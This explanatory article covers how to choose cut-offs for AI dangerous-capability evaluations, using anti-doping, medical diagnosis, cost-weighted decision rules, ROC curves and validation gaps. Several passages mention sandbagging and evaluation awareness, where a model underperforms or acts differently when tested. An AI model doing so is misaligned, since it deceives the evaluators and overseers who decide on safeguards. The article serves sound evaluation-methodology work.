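# Setting decision thresholds for dangerous-capability evaluations when the test is not fully validated

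## What a capability evaluation decides and how it can err

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks linked to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and often during its development too. If the results suggest that the model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer adds safeguards, such as misuse filters, tighter security or access limited to vetted users, or pauses the work. Otherwise, the model goes ahead with its existing protections. Someone therefore has to decide which results count as positive, usually without knowing how often the test is wrong.

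OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026, after a few days of internal testing showed significant advances in the coding and cyber skills of Astra, an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy. While the result was still inconclusive, OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and kept testing. More than three weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

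Developers would not need capability evaluations if they put strong safeguards on every model. But safeguards often restrict beneficial uses or slow development, so developers want them only where the risk justifies these drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives this as the reason for having evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's newer safety requirements slow its releases.

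### What the tests look like

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how a biological evaluation can be run as a controlled trial. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. Evaluators then measure the uplift, which is how much access to the model raises the success rate above what people achieve with the other resources open to them. These trials are slow, so developers also use written tests, such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and compare the model's scores with those of human experts.

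A common test of cyber skills is the "capture the flag" exercise. Evaluators hide a piece of data in a practice system with known weaknesses, and the model has to find a way in and retrieve it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these exercises cover only limited aspects of a real attack.

All of these are proxy tasks, which stand in for something the evaluator cannot ethically or affordably observe. Nobody can ask an amateur to build a bioweapon and see whether it works, but, as Shah and colleagues put it, an evaluator can check whether a model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Newer proxies are closer to laboratory work but still differ from it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation.

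### Harm, threshold, score and cut-off

Discussions of these tests often confuse four things that need separate names. The harm is the event that everyone wants to prevent. The capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The score is the test's output. The cut-off is the score at or beyond which the developer treats the result as positive. The table shows all four for a biological evaluation, alongside their counterparts in anti-doping. The biological entries use wording from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy behind the Astra decision.

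| | Biological misuse of an AI model | Doping in sport |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attack that kills or gravely injures thousands of people | Unfair competition and damage to athletes' health |
| Condition in words (for AI, the capability threshold) | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | The athlete used a prohibited substance or method |
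| Score | Percentage of correct answers on a test of hazardous biological knowledge | Amount of a substance, or a ratio of substances, in blood or urine |
| Cut-off | 80% | The decision limit, beyond which the laboratory reports a positive finding |

The 80% cut-off is a real figure, of the kind OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". OpenAI applied it to GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model it released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. The accompanying *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology as well as the knowledge test. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model answered 78.3% of the knowledge-test questions correctly, just under the cut-off, and refused to answer 9.4%. Because a refusal can conceal knowledge, OpenAI also computed a score that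 counts every refusal as a correct answer. That score was 85.0%, so whether the model exceeded the threshold depended on how refusals were scored.

According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, but differ in what they will answer and who may use them. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3% when refusals earned no credit, a 15-point gap from GPT-Rosalind-6. Because the weights are identical, this gap shows that the raw score does not reliably measure what they make possible. OpenAI classed GPT-Rosalind-6 as "High", one level below "Critical", because it passed the cut-off on three of four tests after adjustment for refusals. The company added that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

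Errors can enter at every step from defining the harm to setting the cut-off. Capability is only an indirect proxy for risk, as Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges. The Forum defends using capability thresholds anyway, arguing that nobody can yet estimate the risk itself reliably. Developers also disagree about what a threshold should describe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the large developers' cyber thresholds and finds that Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's, even if both developers agreed on every test result.

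Two biology studies illustrate how a skill can differ from the danger it is meant to indicate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. A developer's estimate of uplift would therefore have depended on whether it tested protocol writing or laboratory work. The laboratory result does not rule out an effect, and the models used in that trial are now old.

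Turning ability into a score can also introduce error. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for dangerous-capability testing, points out that measuring knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. It also notes that a refusal rate alone understates risk, because a model may refuse most requests and still give usable help on the few it answers.

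Finally, an evaluation may have no numerical cut-off. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) allows the cut-off to be, for example, a test score, a count of vulnerabilities found or a described level of performance, but says the people involved must agree on it when they design the test, before there are results. In practice, developers fall short of this, for reasons covered in the later section on their named thresholds. When Anthropic published results for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in November 2026, the commentator thezvi complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it was unclear what higher number would have triggered the next biological threshold.

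### False positives and false negatives

A test with a cut-off can give a wrong result in two ways. A false positive is a positive result when the dangerous capability (or, in sport, the prohibited act) is absent. A false negative, or miss, is a negative result when it is present.

A capability evaluation can give a false positive when the test questions were in the model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory of the answers. False negatives have more causes. The model may refuse the task, or the evaluators may give it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI treats a model's performance in any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do later, because techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving.

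Two rates describe how often a test errs. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the test reports as positive, such as the fraction of doping athletes that a drug test catches. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the test reports as negative, such as the fraction of clean athletes that a drug test clears. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. The choice of cut-off depends on how serious each error is, which the next section discusses.

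Neither rate gives the probability that a particular positive is correct. That probability, the positive predictive value, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested cases in which the condition is present. People often confuse these quantities. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive. That figure covers only men already known to be ill and doesn't include healthy men who also test positive, so it doesn't show that a man who tests positive almost certainly has the cancer.

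Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 athletes, 5% of whom are doping, using a test with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity. These figures are invented to show how large the effect can be.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doping | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not doping | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 295 | 9,705 | 10,000 |

The test is right about 99 of every 100 clean athletes, and still 95 of its 295 positives, about a third, are false. The reason is that clean athletes outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields a lot of errors. In general:

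positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Here that is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0095), or 68%. Now raise the specificity to 99.99% and leave everything else alone. The expected number of false positives falls from 95 to about one, against the same 200 true ones. (The example gives the improvement away for free. A laboratory that gets it simply by moving the cut-off will catch fewer than 200.)

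The base rate matters as much, and nobody knows it for doping in sport. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* puts most estimates of doping prevalence between 5% and 18%, and *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* cites a review with estimates from 0% to 73%. If the invented test had 99% specificity, about 10% of positives would be false at a base rate of 18%, and 71% at a base rate of 1%. The laboratory could not tell from the test alone whether a positive result was fairly good or rather poor evidence.

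A negative result from a test that misses more than half of its targets changes the probability very little. In the table, 300 of the 9,705 athletes who tested negative are doping, which is 3.1%, compared with 5% before testing. This matters more for AI than for sport because, as Shah and colleagues describe, developers typically use evaluations to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability and so needs no further safeguards. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has the capability, and runs a test with the same invented error rates (40% sensitivity, 99% specificity). After a negative result, the probability is still 38%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and low sensitivity is one possible reason.

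### Why anti-doping is a useful comparison

Anti-doping authorities, like AI developers, have to draw inferences from indirect measurements, and they have worked on this problem for longer. A laboratory can detect a prohibited substance in a sample, but it cannot observe the act of doping. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* notes that the body clears most substances quickly, leaving only a short window for detection.

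An athlete who dopes also has a motive to hide it, and *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* notes that low doses shorten the detection window further. The nearest equivalent in AI is sandbagging, which OpenAI defines as responding to evaluations in a way that diverges significantly from performance under real conditions. Whether or not "motive" is the right word for a model, sandbagging makes the score understate the model's ability. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI found more signs of such evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to results thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

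In both fields, a positive result has serious consequences. An athlete may face a ban, and a developer may have to hold back a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Because athletes can challenge a ban before arbitrators, anti-doping, unlike AI evaluation, has a record of cut-offs that experts attacked and defended in public and that the authorities then had to set again.

The comparison has limits. Laboratories test thousands of athletes, so they can at least treat the base rate as a frequency, whereas a developer tests a handful of models, each different from the last, and must judge the base rate for a single case. The developer is often also the tester, with a commercial interest in a negative result. Outside evaluators only partly correct for this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the group first got access to the model on 26 October and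 delivered its final report on 13 November, and that the model went public four days later.

Doping tests put specificity ahead of sensitivity, even though many dopers will escape as a result, according to *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI developers may prefer the opposite and send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. Both policies could be right, since the errors have different consequences in the two fields. In either field, testers must choose a cut-off for a test whose error rates are unknown or disputed, weighing the consequences of a false alarm, a miss, and the resulting sanction or safeguard.

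## How the costs of error fix the cut-off

Suppose an evaluator knows exactly how often a test errs at every possible cut-off. Evaluators rarely know this about real tests, but this simple case shows what the choice of cut-off depends on, and any rule for a test whose error rates are less certain has to start from it.

To set a cut-off, someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is, as well as how often it occurs. CREATE (2022), a University of Southern California centre that studies terrorism risk, explains why in a report on algorithms that help officials decide whom to put on a no-fly list. However accurate the algorithm, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones, so any cut-off will flag some harmless people, miss some dangerous ones, or do both.

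### The cost rule

Imagine that a developer has just seen a model's score and now thinks there is a probability p that the model is dangerous. If the developer treats the result as positive, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it treats the result as negative, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. A positive decision is therefore cheaper when

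p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the developer should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify acting.

The formula also works backwards, from a decision to the costs that would justify it. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would give such patients anticoagulants even if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. That makes sense if failing to treat a clot is 9 to 19 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have one.

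In the formula, C_FP is how much worse a false positive is than a correct negative, and C_FN is how much worse a miss is than a correct positive. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives an example from lead poisoning, using costs that two medical researchers estimated in 1991. A false positive cost $168 and a correct negative $63, so the error added $105. A miss cost $6,159 and a detected case $4,361, so the miss added $1,798. The ratio of C_FN to C_FP is therefore about 17 to 1, less than half the ratio of the two errors' total costs.

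When an evaluation misses a dangerous AI model, the loss from that error is only the harm that extra safeguards would have prevented. If the safeguards would have failed anyway, or if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the loss is small even when the attack is terrible.

The probability p depends partly on the score and partly on what the developer believed before the test. Bayes' theorem separates the two:

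p / (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

Here π is the prior probability, the developer's estimate before testing that the model is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often dangerous models get this score than safe models do. Combining this with the cost rule, the developer should treat the result as positive when

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace an equivalent formula to 1954 work on detecting electronic signals. They point out that a decision maker who can't estimate each cost separately can use the ratio of the costs instead.

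### A worked example

Take a test on which the scores of safe models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of dangerous models follow the same curve shifted up, with mean 2. One model in ten is dangerous, so π is 0.1. At a score of x, the dangerous curve is e^(2x − 2) times as high as the safe one, and this is the likelihood ratio. Setting it equal to the right-hand side of the rule and solving for x gives

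cut-off = 1 + ½ ln[(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π]

With equal costs, the expression in square brackets is 9, and the cut-off is 2.10. The table gives the results for other costs.

| Relative cost of the errors | Act if probability of danger exceeds | Cut-off | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive 100 times worse | 99% | 4.40 | 0.0005% | 99% |
| False positive 10 times worse | 91% | 3.25 | 0.06% | 89% |
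| Equal | 50% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 54% |
| Miss 10 times worse | 9% | 0.95 | 17% | 15% |
| Miss 100 times worse | 1% | −0.20 | 58% | 1.4% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. Only the costs differ, and each tenfold change in their ratio moves the cut-off by 1.15.

Using the wrong row can greatly increase the harm from errors. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, but the developer uses 2.10, the cut-off for equally bad errors. Out of 1,000 models, the developer will flag about 16 safe ones and miss 54 dangerous ones. If a false positive counts as one unit of harm, the total is about 5,400 units. At the right cut-off of −0.20, the developer will flag 523 safe models and miss one or two dangerous ones, for a total of about 660 units.

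When a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the best cut-off misses more than half of the dangerous models, even though the test is fairly good. Nine models in ten are safe, so a lower cut-off would add more false positives than it removed misses. If half of all models were dangerous, the best cut-off would be 1, and each error rate would be 16%.

A low base rate can outweigh even a lopsided cost ratio. Kaivanto and Steel take a 1971 estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and apply it to a hypothetical test weaker than the one above. At a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, their figure for the United States, the best cut-off catches only about one case in seven. At 87 in 10,000, the prevalence in Zambia's Lusaka province, the best cut-off catches 96% of cases but also flags 78% of healthy people.

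In aircraft inspection, a missed crack in a wing endangers many passengers, while a false alarm costs money and inconvenience. Those costs alone would suggest a low cut-off, but Swets and colleagues observe that cracks are so rare that even a moderate cut-off tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. An AI developer likewise can't justify a low cut-off solely because a miss would be catastrophic. It also has to judge how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing.

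### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a test's sensitivity on the vertical axis and its false-positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off. A very high cut-off is in the bottom left corner, where the test flags nothing. As the cut-off falls, the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the test flags everything.

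A test that does no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line, and a better test gives a curve that bulges towards the top left. The area under the curve therefore measures accuracy independently of any cut-off. In the worked example it is 0.92, so a randomly chosen dangerous model has a 92% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen safe one.

The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that cut-off, so the cost rule picks the point where the slope is (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π. Lowering the cut-off slightly catches a few more dangerous models and flags a few more safe ones. The extra catches are worth the extra false alarms only where the curve is steeper than this value. In the example, the best slope is 9 for equal costs, 0.09 when a miss is 100 times worse, and 900 when a false positive is 100 times worse. According to Swets and colleagues, the cut-offs people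 use in practice usually fall between slopes of about 5 and 1/5, so the extreme rows of the table are well outside normal diagnostic practice.

Plotting results this way can also reveal that nobody has set a cut-off. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks; 121 of the technicians used ultrasound. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked specimen. Accuracy also varied widely between bases, but Swets and colleagues took the spread in false alarms as evidence that the technicians' cut-offs were completely inconsistent.

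### Fixing the false-positive rate first

Many fields instead use the Neyman-Pearson rule. The tester first decides what false-positive rate is tolerable, then sets the cut-off to catch as many true positives as that limit allows. With a 5% limit, the cut-off in the worked example is 1.64, and the test misses 36% of dangerous models.

This rule is attractive because the tester needs neither a prior probability nor an estimate of costs, and in a simple case like this one can find the cut-off from the scores of safe models alone. It also gives every innocent person the same known risk of a false accusation, regardless of how many other people are guilty, which is useful to an authority that has to defend its decisions to the people it accuses.

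However, the rule doesn't specify how bad a miss is. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work out what a given false-positive rate implies about this. For the test in the example, the slope of the ROC curve at 5% is 3.63. If one model in ten is dangerous, the 5% limit minimises expected harm only when a miss is about 2.5 times as bad as a false positive. If one in a hundred is dangerous, a miss would have to be 27 times as bad. If half are dangerous, a false positive would have to be 3.6 times as bad as a miss. A tester who always uses 5% is therefore acting as if the relative harm of the two errors changed whenever the base rate did.

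A stricter limit on false positives implies giving them more weight relative to misses. A false-positive rate of 0.01% puts the cut-off at 3.72 and misses 96% of dangerous models. If one model in ten is dangerous, that cut-off would minimize the expected harm from errors only if a false positive were about 26 times as bad as a miss.

Kaivanto and Steel caution that these calculations don't reveal anyone's motives, since people often adopt a conventional limit out of habit. Herzog (2016) reports in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision makers in health care are often unable or unwilling to state the trade-off behind their cut-off, or unaware that they have made one. Calculating the trade-off at least lets other people check whether they agree with it.

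### Sanctions on people and safeguards on products

In doping tests, a false positive can lead to a ban that ends an innocent athlete's career, whereas a miss leaves one more doper in competition. If a wrongful ban is 100 times as bad as a miss, the cut-off in the worked example is 4.40. In capability evaluations, a false positive puts unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model, whereas a miss could contribute to mass deaths. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is −0.20. Both ratios are invented, but they show why cut-offs tend to be higher when a positive result leads to sanctions on people than when it leads to safeguards on products.

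Manufacturers of HIV tests originally chose cut-offs for screening donated blood, where a false positive meant throwing away a pint of good blood. When doctors later began using the tests to diagnose people, the cut-offs stayed the same. Swets and colleagues argue that the cut-offs should have changed, because a false positive now meant further tests for an uninfected person and, in insurance examinations, could have lifelong consequences. They also found no published rationale for the original cut-offs.

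The contrast between athletes and AI models leaves out some of the people affected. Safeguards on an AI model also burden innocent users, such as a biologist whose legitimate question the model refuses to answer, and a popular model may have millions of users. In sport, missed dopers harm clean rivals by taking their medals and prize money. Suppose that counting these people multiplies the harm from a false positive by ten for the AI model, and the harm from a miss by ten in sport. The AI cut-off then rises from −0.20 to 0.95, and the doping cut-off falls from 4.40 to 3.25. The cut-offs are closer but still well apart, and both corrections would have to be a hundredfold for them to meet at 2.10.

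The difference depends on how severe the response is compared with the harm it prevents, and the distinction between people and products is only a rough guide to that. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, notes that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid missing heart attacks, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both make decisions about people, but an unnecessary night in hospital is much less serious than an unjust prison sentence. Likewise, withholding a model from everyone calls for stronger evidence than adding a filter.

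The cost rule adds up costs regardless of who bears them, so a small nuisance to ten million users could outweigh a wrongful ban. Many people would object that punishing an innocent person is a different kind of wrong, which no amount of inconvenience can outweigh. Someone who holds this view can assign wrongful punishment a very high cost, or cap the false-positive rate, as Neyman and Pearson did, and accept the resulting misses.

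The cut-off also depends on who estimates the costs. The 1971 tuberculosis figure came from asking physicians to value correct and mistaken diagnoses, including the effects on their own self-esteem and reputation with colleagues. An AI developer's commercial interest in a negative result can distort its estimates too, because most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high.

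### Milder responses need less evidence

In practice, the developer can choose among several safeguards, not just whether to act, and each safeguard needs its own cut-off. Suppose a dangerous model released without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Monitoring its users costs 1 unit and prevents half of the harm. Restricting access to vetted users costs 20 units and prevents 90% of it. The developer pays these costs whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

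The expected net benefit is 50p − 1 for monitoring and 90p − 20 for restricting access, where p is the probability of danger. Monitoring is therefore better than doing nothing once p exceeds 2%, and restricting access is better than monitoring only when p exceeds 47.5%. These two probabilities correspond to two cut-offs on the test in the worked example.

| Score | Probability of danger | Best response |
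|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Below 2% | None |
| 0.15 to 2.05 | 2% to 47.5% | Monitoring |
| Above 2.05 | Above 47.5% | Restricted access |

If monitoring weren't available, the developer should restrict access at any probability above 22%, or any score above 1.47. With monitoring as a milder option, the developer starts acting on much weaker evidence but needs stronger evidence to restrict access.

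Swets and colleagues report that a less invasive needle biopsy made false positives in breast cancer diagnosis less harmful, and they suggest that radiologists may have lowered their cut-offs as a result.

Gathering more evidence can also be a middle response. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test. Above the upper one, it is likely enough to treat without exposing the patient to the test's risks. The physician should test when the probability falls between the two. Many American law schools similarly presume that applicants above one score will get in and that those below another won't, and the admissions committee looks more closely at everyone in between.

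An AI developer with several levels of safeguards needs more than one cut-off, because it has several decisions to make. In August 2026, while the evidence was inconclusive, OpenAI chose a middle response by tightening its controls on Astra and continuing to test.

### Who should judge the costs

If the right cut-off depends on how bad each error is, a scientist who sets it is making a moral judgement. Philosophers call the general claim the argument from inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability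 the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this. He also quoted Neyman's view that which of the two errors matters more "is a subjective matter".

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe might justify treating the monkeys but not the children. If the laboratory only declares the batch safe or unsafe, it can't serve both. Jeffrey therefore wanted scientists to report the probability and let each user decide.

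Rudner had anticipated this suggestion. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so has already judged the evidence for that figure good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious against his view, and that the difficulties might prove fatal to it.

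Douglas gives a more practical reason for doubting that scientists can leave the costs to others. In a study published in 1978, researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Someone had to decide how to classify each unclear slide before there was any probability to report. Counting too few tumours would make dioxin look safer than it was and lead to weak regulation, while counting too many would lead to needless regulation. Douglas adds that scientists often can't measure how much uncertainty such choices introduce, so they can't report it as an error margin.

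In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. One of her reasons is that these advisers can't freely choose the form in which they communicate their results.

Jeffrey's proposal still works well for the cut-off. An evaluator can publish a test's ROC curve, and a developer, a regulator and a critic can each find the best cut-off for their own estimates of the costs of error and the base rate. But the curve depends on how the evaluator scored the answers, and Douglas's point applies to that scoring. OpenAI faced such a choice when it decided how to count GPT-Rosalind-6's refusals, which determined whether the model passed the cut-off on the knowledge test.

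## How a detector's validation can be incomplete

In the previous section's worked examples, each test's error rates were given. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them by running the test on positive and negative reference cases and comparing the results with the truth. Validation is the evidence that a test measures what it should, with known error rates, in the conditions where it will be used. Gaps in that evidence can leave the false-positive rate, the miss rate, or both unknown. Some gaps bias the estimates in a predictable direction, and whoever sets the cut-off can allow for that bias.

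### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if that result is correct. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Averaging repeated readings reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the three-kilogram error.

Reliability is easier to check than validity, because the evaluator only has to run the test again. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for the same information in several wordings, so that a score doesn't depend on one phrasing. If a model answers every version correctly, it probably knows the fact. But the evaluator can't learn from rewording the question whether knowing the fact would help someone build a weapon, which is a matter of validity.

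Poor reliability causes both false positives and false negatives among models close to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 80%, a model that scores 78% on one run and 82% on the next tests negative or positive by chance. Poor validity can affect every model, however far its score is from the cut-off.

### Rare errors and small samples

Suppose a laboratory tests n clean athletes and every result is negative. The true false-positive rate could still be above zero, because the laboratory may have been lucky. If the rate is f, the chance of n negatives in a row is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest rate that the laboratory can't exclude with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

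(1 − f)^n = 0.05

When f is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

| Clean cases tested, with no false positives | The true rate could be as high as | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Practically none |

A laboratory therefore needs to test about 30,000 clean athletes, with no positives, to show that a test wrongly flags no more than 1 clean athlete in 10,000. If one athlete tests positive, the laboratory needs about 47,000. An observed rate of zero from a smaller sample can be too low but not too high, so it may make the test look safer for clean athletes than it is.

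The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten samples from each of 3,000 athletes provide less evidence than one sample from each of 30,000, because someone with a naturally high level may test high every time. Similarly, asking one model a thousand questions can measure its score precisely, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the test misclassifies models, because each model counts as one case. If an evaluator tested ten harmless models and all were negative, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

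Few laboratories can recruit 30,000 people. A laboratory can instead test a few hundred, fit a curve to their scores, and use it to estimate how many clean people would score above a given cut-off. If the curve is normal, 1 score in 10,000 is more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. But hardly any of the data are that far above the mean, so the estimate depends on the shape of curve the laboratory assumed.

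Suppose 1% of clean athletes have a harmless condition that raises their scores by three standard deviations. A sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. In that case, the laboratory would set its cut-off at about 3.72 standard deviations above the mean and expect to flag 1 clean athlete in 10,000, but it would actually flag about 1 in 400. If the real curve instead has a shorter tail than the assumed one, the cut-off is higher than it needs to be and the test misses more dopers. Experts disputed the growth hormone cut-offs partly over this kind of extrapolation, as a later section describes.

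### Reference cases that may be mislabelled

A laboratory that recruits supposedly clean athletes can't be sure that they are clean. The invented test from the first section catches 40% of dopers and wrongly flags 1% of clean athletes. If 50 of 1,000 reference athletes are secretly doping, about 20 of them will test positive, along with nine or ten clean athletes. The laboratory, believing that all 1,000 are clean, will estimate a false-positive rate of 3%, three times the true figure. If it raises the cut-off to bring that estimate down to 1%, it will miss more dopers than it needs to.

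The laboratory could instead exclude anyone with a suspiciously high score, but this would also remove clean athletes whose scores are naturally high. They are the people most at risk of a false accusation, so the laboratory would underestimate the false-positive rate. Without independent evidence of who doped, it can't tell how many high scores to exclude.

AI developers face a version of this problem when they compare models. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer clears a new model because it scores consistently lower on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in an area such as biology than an older model already judged safe to release. The older model serves as the negative reference case, so if the developer misjudged it, some of the models cleared by comparison may be misses too. The absence of a known attack is only weak evidence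 that the older model was safe, because very few people try to build biological weapons.

### Too few known positives

To measure sensitivity, an evaluator needs cases known to be positive. A small sample makes this estimate uncertain too. If a test detects all ten of ten known dopers, its sensitivity could still be as low as 74%.

Known positives also tend to be easy to detect. An athlete caught after a heavy dose gives a clearer signal than one who takes small, carefully timed doses. A laboratory that measures sensitivity on athletes like the first will overestimate it for athletes like the second, and will therefore underestimate how many dopers it misses.

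Capability evaluators have almost no confirmed dangerous models to check their tests against. For example, nobody has a set of models known to have enabled novices to build biological weapons, so nobody can check what share of such models a test would flag. Evaluators often compare models with human experts instead, and treat a model that matches the experts as potentially dangerous. This threshold is a sensible guess, but it doesn't show how many dangerous models would score below it.

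### Unrealistic conditions and evasive subjects

A test's error rates may be well measured in one setting but different in another. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of asking a model to find a weakness in computer code. If the weakness is described online, the model may look it up, so a good result won't show that it can discover new ones. The evaluator can prevent this kind of false positive by switching off internet access, but real attackers have the internet, so the test may then understate what they could do with the model and miss a dangerous capability.

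Subjects can also adapt to a test. Volunteers who take a drug for a validation study have no reason to hide it, so the sensitivity measured on them will be higher than the test's sensitivity for athletes who do have a reason. Sandbagging by an AI model, described in the first section, would have the same effect.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for example by improving the prompts, supplying tools or allowing more attempts. Too little elicitation makes scores too low, so the test misses dangerous models. Lowering the cut-off can compensate, but only if the evaluator has some idea of how much ability the test failed to bring out.

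*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help.

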